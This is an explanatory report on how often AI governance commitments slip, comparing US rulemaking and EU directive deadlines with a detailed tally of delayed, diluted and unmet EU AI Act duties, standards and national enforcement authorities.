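# How often AI governance commitments slip, and what planners should assume

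## What counts as a slipped AI commitment?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, official guidance and company policies that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is made up of commitments, which are public promises by a government, standards body or company to do a stated thing, usually by a stated date. For example, a parliament adopts a law and sets the day, sometimes years away, when firms must start to obey it. A standards body agrees to deliver a technical document by a certain month, or a company announces that it will publish a safety policy before its next large model comes out.

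An AI commitment slips when what was promised comes late, comes in a weaker form, never comes, or is withdrawn. How often this happens matters to anyone whose plan for AI safety relies on a rule being in force by a given year. The rate depends a good deal on what one counts as slippage.

### The life of a binding rule

A binding rule takes effect in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021. Following the usual sequence, the European Parliament and the member states' governments then negotiated the text, reached a deal in December 2023 and finished adopting it in mid-2024. The Act "entered into force" on 1 August 2024, but no firm had to do anything yet. The date that matters to a firm is the application date, when a legal duty starts to bind. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU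 AI Act* lists several, from February 2025, when the first bans took effect, to August 2028.

A duty also needs supporting documents. A law may require a system to be accurate and secure, but someone has to specify which tests would prove it. In the EU, harmonised standards do this. The JRC, the European Commission's in-house research centre, explains that European standards organisations draft them at the Commission's request, and that once they are published in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply. If the standards are late, the duty can still apply, but each firm must work out for itself how to show compliance.

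Then someone must be responsible for checking compliance. The AI Act divides this work between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, which each member state had to name by 2 August 2025. A year after that deadline, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still noted that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating those authorities and giving them enough resources. The last stage is first enforcement, when an authority uses its powers on a firm.

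A rule can be on time at one of these stages and late at the next. For example, the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, that can do many different tasks. The law called for a code of practice, a document explaining how to meet the duties, by 2 May 2025. The code missed that deadline, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The Commission received the final text on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). That was ten weeks late and left developers 23 days before the duties began, on schedule, on 2 August 2025.

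For the following year the duties bound developers, but the Commission could not act on a breach. It gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one, and after that risks a fine.

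This rule's code was late, but its application date held. The enforcement powers also came on schedule, one year after the application date, as the law had provided from the start. That gap is a planned lag and does not count as slippage, although it still left anyone who needed a working enforcer in the autumn of 2025 without one. For models already on the market before the duties began, the planned lag is two years.

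A delay at one stage can also cause a delay at another. The AI Act set separate application dates for its duties on high-risk AI systems, which are those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, or built into regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those dates. The stated reason was that standards, guidance and national authorities were all behind schedule. A late supporting document therefore sometimes, but not always, delays the main date, and an observer who tracks only the application date gets no warning of that delay.

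### Pledges without an enforcer

A voluntary company pledge goes through far fewer stages. The company announces that it will do something, and later it either does so or doesn't. No legislature votes on the text, no authority has the job of checking the result, and nobody can order the company to keep a pledge merely because it made one. A company that breaks its pledge may still lose the trust of customers, staff or legislators, and consumer-protection law can sometimes apply if it misleads the public about its products.

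The EU's code of practice falls between a voluntary commitment and a legal requirement. The Commission calls it a voluntary tool, and developers may refuse to sign it, but those that refuse must still comply with the AI Act and prove their compliance another way. Frontier safety frameworks are companies' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Many of them began without a law like the AI Act behind them.

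Outsiders can trace a change to a law more easily than a change to a company's commitment. To move the dates for its high-risk AI rules, the EU had to pass a new regulation through Parliament and Council, with 47 recitals setting out its reasons, all on the public record. A company can replace a document on its website, and anyone who wants to know what changed must have kept the old copy.

Company pledges also often lack a calendar date. Some are if-then commitments, in which the company promises to adopt a specified safeguard once a model reaches a specified capability. The promise falls due at that point, and the company usually measures the capability itself.

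### Four kinds of slippage

Suppose a government promises that from 1 January 2027 every employer that screens job applicants with AI must pay an outside auditor to check the software once a year. This promise can go wrong in four ways.

In December 2026 the government may announce that the duty will start on 1 January 2028 instead. This would count as a delay, because a commitment is delayed when what was promised happens after the original date or when whoever made the commitment reschedules it to a later date.

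Dilution means that a commitment takes effect with weaker or narrower duties than first promised. For example, the audit duty might start on 1 January 2027 as promised, but with employers now allowed to audit their own software and firms with fewer than 1,000 staff exempt. A headline saying that the audit law had taken effect on schedule would be accurate but would omit these changes.

Non-performance means that a deadline passes without the promised action, and nobody cancels the commitment or sets a new date. This would happen if the labour ministry had also promised to publish a list of approved auditors by the same date and did not publish it. The promise would still formally stand. These cases are the easiest to overlook because ministries do not announce them.

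Finally, a new government may repeal the audit law. Withdrawal means that the maker of a promise repeals, revokes or drops it.

The kinds of slippage can overlap, and one can turn into another. A standard that comes out a year late with half its tests missing is both delayed and diluted, and should be recorded once and marked as both. If the ministry publishes its list of auditors in June, the case changes from non-performance to delay.

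Dilution takes the most judgment to identify. The AI Act originally obliged firms that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and this duty applied on time in February 2025. The European Union rewrote it in 2026. Firms must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. According to the recitals, the amending regulation's extra measures leave the level of protection intact, and the wording was softened because a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and weighed most on small ones. That reason may well be right, but the change still counts as dilution because the later text requires less than the first. A commitment can slip for good reasons, and planners who had counted on the original duty can no longer rely on it.

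### What goes into the count

A commitment here is a dated promise from a body with the power to carry it out: a legislature that has adopted a law, a president who has signed an order, a standards organisation that has accepted a deadline, or a company that has published a policy about its own conduct. A bill that has only been introduced doesn't count, because legislators introduce many bills they never expect to pass. Counting each of those as a broken promise would make every legislature look unreliable and wouldn't show what happens to rules that are adopted. The dates in the Act of 2024 therefore count as commitments, but the Commission's draft of April 2021 does not.

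The promise must also have a date, or at least a trigger that an outsider could recognise. The Digital Omnibus on AI requires the Commission to publish certain guidelines for high-risk systems by 1 August 2027 at the latest, which counts. It also says that the Commission should have measures supporting the high-risk duties in place "in due time", which does not count, although it may matter far more. A tally of dated promises therefore leaves out the vaguest ones, including those of institutions that avoid naming dates, and there is no particular reason to think those fare better.

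Delay runs from the first date promised, even if that date is later revised. Official pages can obscure the first date. Before the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* listed 2 August 2026 as the deadline for every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for testing AI systems. The current version lists 2 August 2027. It marks some amended entries with asterisks, but not this one, and it omits the old dates, so a reader relying on it would see no delay.

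Each dated duty counts as one entry, so a single law can supply a dozen. A new promise gets its own entry and does not cancel an old one. For example, the regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, but the postponement still counts as a slip. One political decision can also move several dates at once, as happened with the high-risk duties. Ten slipped entries may therefore reflect only three or four decisions, which would make them weaker evidence than ten independent failures.

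### Why one record gives several rates

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If 6 of 20 earlier rules came late, then 30% is a sensible first guess at the chance that the next one will too, before anyone looks at its politics. The past cases judged comparable enough to use are called the reference class, and most of the argument is about which cases to include. Someone waiting on a European technical standard could use other European technical standards, all European deadlines, or all promises about AI made anywhere. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but may hold only a handful of examples, and broadening it adds many that are irrelevant.

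Even after we choose which commitments to count, the slip rate depends on what "kept" means. Here are ten invented promises, all due on 1 January of the same year, which someone checks exactly twelve months later.

| Invented promise | What happened | Done by the date? | Done by now? | Done as first promised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label chatbots | On time, in full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register of government AI systems | On time, in full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
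| Ban on social scoring | On time, in full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | On time, large firms only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company pledge of outside testing | On time, but staff do the testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open a safety institute | 4 months late, in full | No | Yes | No |
| Guidance for hospitals | 6 months late, much thinner | No | Yes | No |
| Technical standard on accuracy | 9 months late, in full | No | Yes | No |
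| Licences for large models | Nothing yet | No | No | No |
| Report large training runs | Revoked before it began | No | No | No |
| **Slippage rate** | | **50%** | **20%** | **70%** |

All three rates are correct, though a minister defending the record would quote the 20% and a critic the 70%. A fourth measure, based on a rule's strength and not its date, again gives 50%, but it counts a different set of five promises as kept. It adds the institute and the accuracy standard and removes incident reporting and the testing pledge.

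The "done by the date" measure is fixed once the date has passed, but "done by now" tends to improve over time, so tallies of it made in 2026 and 2030 could differ widely even if nobody had become more punctual. For a planner who needs a rule to be working by a certain year, the useful columns are those that take the date into account, and the last column is the safest if the plan depends on the rule's full strength.

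The licensing rule in the table is what statisticians call a censored case, because it was still unfinished at the time of counting and its final delay is unknown. The three late promises that arrived took 4, 6 and 9 extra months, an average of a little over 6. The licensing rule is already 12 months late, so if it arrived tomorrow, the average would rise to nearly 8 months, and each further month of waiting would raise it more. Leaving such cases out makes delays look shorter than they are, because the slowest promises are the most likely to be unfinished. The revoked rule on training runs can't be included in the average because it has no arrival date, so a figure for typical delay has to come with a separate figure for how many promises never arrive.

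## How often do governments miss legal deadlines outside AI?

In the two sets of records large enough to give a rate, governments miss legal deadlines more often than they meet them, but eventually finish most of the work. One set covers US federal agencies, which Congress often orders to write detailed rules by a certain date. The other covers EU member states, which must turn EU directives into national law.

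### US rulemaking deadlines

When Congress passes a law, it often leaves the details to an agency. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public and then issues a final rule, which has the force of law. Congress can set a deadline for the proposed rule or the final rule.

The broadest count of how often agencies meet legal deadlines is in Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, published in August 2015 by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Atherley used the Unified Agenda, a government catalogue in which agencies list their planned rules and any legal deadlines attached to them. He found 4,320 deadlines at 58 agencies between 1995 and 2014. Agencies met 47.4% of the 2,684 that called for a proposed or final rule and came with enough information to check.

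Most of his coding choices favoured the agencies. Where an entry gave only a month, he assumed the agency had acted on the 1st and the deadline fell on the 15th. He counted temporary "interim final" rules as final. Where he could, he also left out deadlines that a lawsuit had delayed or that Congress had agreed to relax. Stricter coding would probably have produced a lower figure.

Atherley also separated direct mandates, in which a new law requires an agency to write a particular rule, from routine deadlines, such as the Energy Department's duty to review its efficiency standards every few years. Agencies met 46.0% of the 1,892 direct mandates and 50.6% of the other 792 deadlines. He sorted them partly by his own judgment, but the gap is small enough that a few misclassified cases would hardly matter.

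Compliance varies much more between years and between agencies. Agencies met more than 70% of the 188 deadlines that fell in 2000, but less than 35% of the 180 that fell in 2011, when deadlines from two huge laws on health care and finance came due together. Among the ten agencies with the most deadlines, five met only about 40%, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met 64.5%. The EPA's own rate fell from 76.2% in 1996–2000 to 28.6% in 2013–2014, so its early record would have been a poor predictor of its later one.

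Courts also set deadlines, usually after someone sues an agency for taking too long. Agencies met nearly 80% of the just under 600 court-set deadlines in Atherley's data, perhaps because a judge can enforce them. More than 500 of these deadlines fell on the EPA and the Interior Department, which also had the best records on Congress's deadlines, so part of the gap between court-set and congressional deadlines reflects which agencies people sued. An agency can also meet a court's deadline and still finish very late. In 1993, a union and a campaign group asked the workplace-safety regulator to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a hazardous industrial compound. The regulator met its court-backed deadline of February 2006 for the final rule.

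The study has several weaknesses. The agencies themselves reported the due dates. The study excluded about 1,100 deadlines for proposed or final rules because they lacked usable information, and if some of those had no completion date because the agency never finished, the 47.4% figure makes agencies look more punctual than they were. The catalogue may also omit rules that agencies never started. The study puts the number of missed deadlines at more than 1,400 in its introduction but nearly 1,300 in its conclusion, and its percentages imply about 1,410.

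The data are also old, and no newer count seems to be as broad. Mastrodimos (2023), in the *Stanford Law Review*, still used the figure of more than 1,400 missed deadlines. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, agreed that agencies regularly miss their deadlines and sometimes never issue the rule.

Narrower counts vary widely. Atherley cites one by the American Action Forum, a think tank, which found in 2012 that agencies had missed 47% of the deadlines in the health-care law. He also cites Public Citizen, a liberal advocacy group, which examined 159 rules with deadlines in 2011 and found that agencies had missed 78%. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites a 2005 review by Congress's auditors, who found that the EPA had missed its deadline on 256 of 338 Clean Air Act actions (76%). That looks very different from Atherley's figure for the EPA,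 but the auditors checked only one demanding set of amendments from 1990, and many of those deadlines fell before his data begin.

Wu also cites a 2008 study by the law professors Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, which found that agencies finished rules an average of 386 days after the deadline, and the most significant rules an average of 508 days after it. Those averages leave out rules that were still unfinished, so the true delays are longer.

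### How long the late rules take

The Dodd-Frank Act shows more fully what happens after a deadline passes. The July 2010 law overhauled financial regulation after the financial crisis and required about 400 new rules. The law firm Davis Polk tracked those rules, and the table below starts with its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and ends with its *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

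| Date of count | Deadlines passed | Met with a final rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 221 | 85 | 38.5% |
| July 2013 | 279 | 107 | 38.4% |
| July 2014 | 280 | 153 | 54.6% |
| March 2015 | 271 | 180 | 66.4% |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 | 77.5% |

These percentages are a "done by now" measure, so they include rules finished after their deadlines. InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) quotes the firm's counting method, under which rules issued after the deadline "appear as final, not missed". A rule due in 2011 that came out in late 2014 therefore counts as met in the last two rows.

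Agencies had a very poor record of meeting the early deadlines. InvestmentNews reported projections for the law's first anniversary, when many of the rules were due. Of the 66 rules due from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main stock-market regulator, 54 would be unfinished and 12 had come out late. The derivatives regulator had 47 due, with 39 unfinished and 8 late, and the banking regulators had 30 due, with 20 unfinished and 10 late. If that breakdown is right, these agencies finished none of the 143 rules on time, although 30 would count as final under Davis Polk's method.

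The percentages in the table also depend on how many deadlines had passed by each date. Between July 2012 and July 2013, the number of finished rules rose by 22, but another 58 deadlines passed, so Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013) gives almost the same percentage as the year before. By July 2013, 279 of the 280 dated requirements had come due, according to beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013), so nearly all the later increase in the percentage came from regulators finishing overdue rules.

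A small part of it came from a change in the count of passed deadlines, from 280 in Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) to 271 in its *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2015). Dividing the 210 finished rules of 2016 by the old total would give 75.0% instead of 77.5%.

Six years after the law passed, 61 of the 271 dated rules were still unfinished, and regulators had not proposed 32 of them. Nearly all of the 61 were at least three years overdue. Requirements without a date did worse, since the 2016 totals imply that regulators had finished 64 of the other 119 (54%), almost none of which had a deadline. Congress may have set dates for the easier or more urgent rules, so this doesn't prove that deadlines speed up the work. But it gives some reason to doubt that undated promises are kept more often than dated ones.

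Wu, citing a congressional committee's online tracker, reports that agencies had written only 224 of the rules by May 2023. This count can't be a continuation of Davis Polk's, which had already reached 274 final rules in 2016. The tracker must have used a different method or fallen out of date.

### Why a 1.1% deficit can hide widespread lateness

An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve. Each member state must then pass or amend its own laws to match, a step called transposition, and report to the European Commission when it has finished. The Commission publishes the results in its Single Market Scoreboard.

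In December 2025, the average EU member state was behind on only 1.1% of the 1,022 directives in force, according to the European Commission. But for the seven directives that had come due in the previous three months, the average share was 61.9%.

Both numbers are correct. The 1.1%, which the Commission calls the transposition deficit, is a share of all directives in force, including many that states transposed long ago, whether on time or late. Suppose the EU has 1,000 directives in force, 20 new ones come due each year, and every state transposes each one exactly six months late. About ten directives would be outstanding at any moment, so the deficit would be 1% even though no state had ever met a deadline.

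The real backlog in December 2025 was 316 missing transpositions, counting a directive once for each state that had not transposed it. The seven newest directives accounted for about 117 of these, or more than a third.

The 61.9% figure is the relevant one for someone waiting for a new rule. It may understate how many states missed the date, because the Commission counted up to three months after the deadlines, when states that were a few weeks late could already have caught up. But the Commission treats a state as late until it has reported every part of the transposition, so some of these states may already have had most of the law in place.

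The Scoreboard also gives an average delay of 9.7 months, which is how long the missing transpositions had been overdue on the day of the count. Their final delays will be longer because they were still incomplete. The average excludes transpositions that states had completed late.

This average can fall while punctuality gets worse. The European Commission's *Enforcement tools* reports an 18% decrease from 11.9 months a year earlier. Part of the decrease was real progress, since the number of directives two or more years overdue in at least one state fell from 19 to 12. But many deadlines had passed just before the count, and the states that missed them were only weeks late, which lowered the average. Over the same year, the backlog grew in 23 of the 27 states.

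### Two recent directives

The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity rules for hospitals, energy networks and other critical services. EU member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law. A week before the deadline, only Belgium had reported doing so fully and only Croatia partially, according to Euronews (2024).

The number of EU states that met the deadline for transposing the NIS2 cybersecurity directive depends on the test used. Cullen International's *EU countries late in transposing new EU cybersecurity rules NIS2* (2024) lists six that had adopted national laws: Belgium, Croatia, Hungary, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. The European Commission's *The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2* (2024) applies a stricter test, full transposition, and reports that proceedings were opened on 28 November against 23 states, including Hungary and Latvia.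 That leaves four of 27, or 15%, and the law firm Pinsent Masons also puts the number that met the deadline at four.

Most of the other states transposed the directive within about 17 months of the deadline. By Cullen International's (2026) counts, the share of states with a law in place rose from 22% at the deadline to 81% by March 2026, when only France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain had not transposed it.

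The last few states have been slow to put the EU's cybersecurity directive into national law. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court and asked for fines (Law Society of Ireland, *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill*, 2026). States rarely pay such fines, because they usually pass the law before the court rules (The Record, *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*). The Dutch parliament approved its law with effect from 15 August (Telecompaper, *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*). Ireland was still non-compliant later that month (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026). Its minister expected to finish by the end of 2026, which would be 26 months late.

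States were late with NIS2, a demanding law covering 18 sectors, but they are also late with more routine laws. The European Single Access Point will be a central portal for information that companies must publish, and states had to adjust their laws by 10 January 2026 so that the information reaches it. Eleven weeks after that deadline, eight states had reported full transposition, five had reported partial transposition and 14 had reported nothing, according to the European Commission's *Transposition status* (2026). The changes affect 15 older directives, so a careless tally could count each late state 15 times.

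These two cases are fairly typical. In March 2026 the European Commission also wrote to 22 states about new banking rules and to 22 about access to electronic evidence. That summer, *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* listed 15 more directives whose deadlines had recently passed. Three states were late on one about testing plant varieties, and all 27 were late on one about the energy performance of buildings. Altogether, 240 of a possible 405 transpositions (59%) were missing or incomplete. The list leaves out any directive that every state transposed on time, which raises the figure, but 59% is still close to the Scoreboard's 61.9%, which covers every directive that came due in its three months.

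### The closest match for AI rules

The Dodd-Frank rules resemble AI rules most closely, while routine reviews of efficiency standards are a poorer match. In both cases, a large new law depends on many new technical documents, and legislators set the deadlines before anyone knew how long the work would take. The standards, guidelines and code of practice that support the EU's AI Act serve much the same purpose as the rules that US financial regulators had to write under Dodd-Frank.

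Davis Polk's later reports don't give an on-time rate for Dodd-Frank. The nearest substitute is Atherley's figure for 2011, when agencies met less than 35% of their deadlines and those from Dodd-Frank and the health-care law dominated. The Dodd-Frank deadlines are far from independent cases, because they all came from one law and the same few regulators had to meet most of them. Atherley's direct mandates, 46.0% of which were met, are a less similar but much broader class.

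NIS2 is a better guide for tasks that the AI Act gives to national governments, such as naming an enforcement authority, because it involved the same 27 governments and a similar subject. The match isn't exact, because the AI Act is a regulation and binds firms directly, without needing national laws to repeat its duties.

All of these classes measure whether someone finished a piece of work. None covers a law's application date, which arrives on its own unless legislators move it. For example, the GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value), gave regulators a year to write the detailed rules. On the deadline, 18 July 2026, rules from the Treasury and three financial regulators were still proposals, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. The delay carries no penalty and does not move the law's start date, as The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS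 Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* points out. The act still takes effect by 18 January 2027.

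## How far has the EU AI Act departed from its timetable?

Most duties in the EU AI Act began to apply on the dates set in 2024. The main exception is the duties on high-risk AI systems, which the EU postponed by 16 months for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, and by 12 months for systems built into regulated products. Nearly all the work meant to support the Act's duties has come late.

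The table covers the Act's dated duties, except periodic reports and reviews. It also includes the technical standards, whose deadline the European Commission set in a separate request. The original dates come from the 2024 text, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the wording changed since then.

| Duty | Original date | What happened | Months late | Slippage |
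|---|---|---|---|---|
| States list their fundamental-rights bodies | 2 Nov 2024 | All 27 had done so by June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| First eight bans | 2 Feb 2025 | Applied on time | 0 | None |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 Feb 2025 | Applied on time, weakened in July 2026 | 0 | Dilution |
| Standard on quality management | Apr 2025 | Adopted July 2026 | 14 | Delay |
| Standards in nine other areas | Apr 2025 | Unfinished in October 2026 | 17 or more | Non-performance |
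| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Delivered 10 July 2025 | 2 | Delay |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | Applied on time | 0 | None |
| Governance and penalty rules | 2 Aug 2025 | Applied on time | 0 | None |
| States name their enforcement authorities | 2 Aug 2025 | 9 of 27 had finished by June 2026 | 10 or more for 18 states | Non-performance |
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | 2 Aug 2025 | Draft in September 2025 | 1 or more | Non-performance |
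| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 Feb 2026 | Draft by June 2026 | 4 or more | Non-performance |
| Template for monitoring systems after sale | 2 Feb 2026 | Became voluntary, now due 2 Sept 2027 | 19 | Delay, dilution |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 Aug 2026 | Applied on time | 0 | None |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content | 2 Aug 2026 | On time for new systems, 2 Dec 2026 for existing ones | 0 or 4 | Partial delay |
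| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2026 | Applied on time | 0 | None |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 Aug 2026 | Moved to 2 Aug 2027 | 12 | Delay |
| High-risk duties, listed areas | 2 Aug 2026 | Moved to 2 Dec 2027 | 16 | Delay, dilution |
| High-risk duties, regulated products | 2 Aug 2027 | Moved to 2 Aug 2028 | 12 | Delay, dilution |
| General-purpose models already on sale in August 2025 | 2 Aug 2027 | Date unchanged | Not due | None so far |
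| High-risk systems public authorities already use | 2 Aug 2030 | Date unchanged | Not due | None so far |
| AI in large EU border and justice databases | 31 Dec 2030 | Date unchanged | Not due | None so far |

"Non-performance" describes the position on the last date shown in the row, so some of these documents may have come out since.

Of the seventeen rows with an original date before December 2026, six cover duties that applied on time and nine were late. Of the other two, the marking duty applied on time for only some systems, and it is unclear how many states published their lists of fundamental-rights bodies by the deadline. Eight of the nine late rows involved writing a document or setting up a body, although at least one state named its authorities on time. The ninth covers the high-risk duties for listed areas, which legislators postponed because the supporting work was behind schedule.

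The rows are not independent. The Digital Omnibus on AI accounts for changes in six of them.

### Duties that applied on schedule

The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Firms had to stop these practices at once, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the bans among the rules that authorities would begin to enforce only in August 2026, 18 months later.

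The duties on general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. These are probably the most important duties in the Act for anyone worried about severe risks from AI, and the Omnibus did not change their dates.

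Two more groups of rules took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Chatbots now have to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and anyone publishing deepfakes has to label them. The Commission also gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), national authorities began enforcing the Act on the same date, although many countries had not yet named their authorities.

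The Omnibus delayed part of the transparency rules, the requirement that developers mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a way that software can detect. It gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, four months longer than the original law. Nearly all the popular image and text generators were on sale by August, so the exception covered most of what people used.

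So far, the Commission has used its new powers mainly to ask questions. It sent its first requests for information in August, and Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in mid-October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

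Some people doubt that enforcement will achieve much. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who urged EU leaders to use all their powers, including fines and removing models from the market. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. An earlier issue of Uuk's newsletter reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The dates held, but four months of enforcement is too little to tell whether the rules work.

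### Technical standards

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft and adopt the harmonised standards for the Act. The European Commission then checks each standard against the law before citing it in the Official Journal. If a system follows a cited standard, a regulator who thinks it breaks the rules has to prove that it does, as the Commission explains.

In May 2023, before the Act was law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. In September 2024 they reported significant delays. The Commission responded with a new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which moved the deadline to 31 August 2025. That gave the two bodies less than ten weeks to finish work in ten areas.

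The standards bodies also missed the new deadline in the Commission's decision, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline of October 2026. But they may have thought the deadline was later. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), their presentation to national officials in September 2025, gives it as August 2026. A standard adopted in July 2026 was a month early by the presentation's date, more than ten months late by the Commission's, and 14 months late by the original deadline, which the table uses.

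The same presentation projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026, while the high-risk duties were still due to start that August. Governments therefore knew, about ten months ahead, that most firms would have to comply without standards. On 30 October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work. Prickett expected the first standard by the end of 2026 (*First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*).

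It came somewhat sooner than that. The standard is EN 18286, on quality management, which means the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. It went through the last stages as follows:

- CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.
- They formally adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
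- They had published it by 30 July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it.
- The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, which gave it legal effect.

One of the ten areas is therefore complete. According to the European Parliament, standards for the other nine were still in development in October 2026: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the procedure for assessing compliance. The standards bodies planned five main standards and several supplementary ones, some covering more than one area, so the number of documents will not be exactly ten.

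Companies now have a recognised standard for organising their compliance work, but they still have none for showing that a hiring tool is accurate enough or that a human can properly oversee it. Accuracy and oversight are closer to what the law is meant to protect.

The first standard took about three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If the others take as long, CEN and CENELEC must adopt them by the end of August 2027 to have them in place when the first high-risk duties start on 2 December. Firms would then have almost no time to apply them. The Commission's request, as adopted, expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend it or issue a third request.

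Late standards leave firms uncertain, and they also mean that some manufacturers must use an outside assessor. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has applied standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the technical requirements for high-risk systems.

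According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, so there was no deadline for these standards that could slip.

### National authorities

By 2 August 2025 each member state had to name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale and can fine firms. A notifying authority approves the outside assessors that test some high-risk systems before sale. In each country, one market surveillance authority also serves as the single point of contact.

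*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, counted single points of contact in eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. In June, a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, classed nine states as "clear", 12 as "partial clarity" and six as "unclear".

These counts differ mainly because they use different criteria. Marcelin used the Commission's list of contact points, so a state needed only one authority to appear on it. The Future of Life Institute required both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority to count a state as complete. Spain, for example, had a market surveillance authority and contact point, but its notifying authority existed only in a draft law, so the institute's tracker marked it as partial. The two counts are also three months apart.

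The tracker classes a state as "partial" if it has named one authority, but also if it has only drafted a bill or made an announcement. According to the tracker's country notes, only Spain among the 12 partial states had formally designated an authority. The other 11 had only proposals. For example, Latvia had a report with recommendations, Romania had a government memorandum, and Poland had a bill that had passed the lower house six days earlier. Counting only formal designations, ten states had named at least one authority and 17 had named none, more than ten months after the deadline.

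Even among the five most populous states, only Italy had finished. Germany's cabinet adopted its draft law in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and the Netherlands published its draft in April.

At most six of the 27 member states (22%) met the deadline. Nine had finished by June 2026, but they include Finland, Italy and Slovenia, whose laws took effect between October 2025 and January 2026. Denmark was on time, with a law that took effect on the day of the deadline. Compliance with the NIS2 cybersecurity directive was similar at first, with 22% of states having a national law at the deadline, and rose to 81% about 17 months later. The AI Act reaches the 17-month mark in January 2027. To match NIS2, 22 states would need to have finished by then, 13 more than in June 2026. Poland may well be one of them, but 12 others would also have to finish.

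The duties that did start on time are weaker in countries that haven't named an authority to enforce them. The AI Office can act on general-purpose models anywhere in the EU, but a firm that sells an emotion-recognition system for offices, built on its own specialised software, answers to the national authority. Where there isn't one, the ban on such systems still applies, but nobody is responsible for enforcing it.

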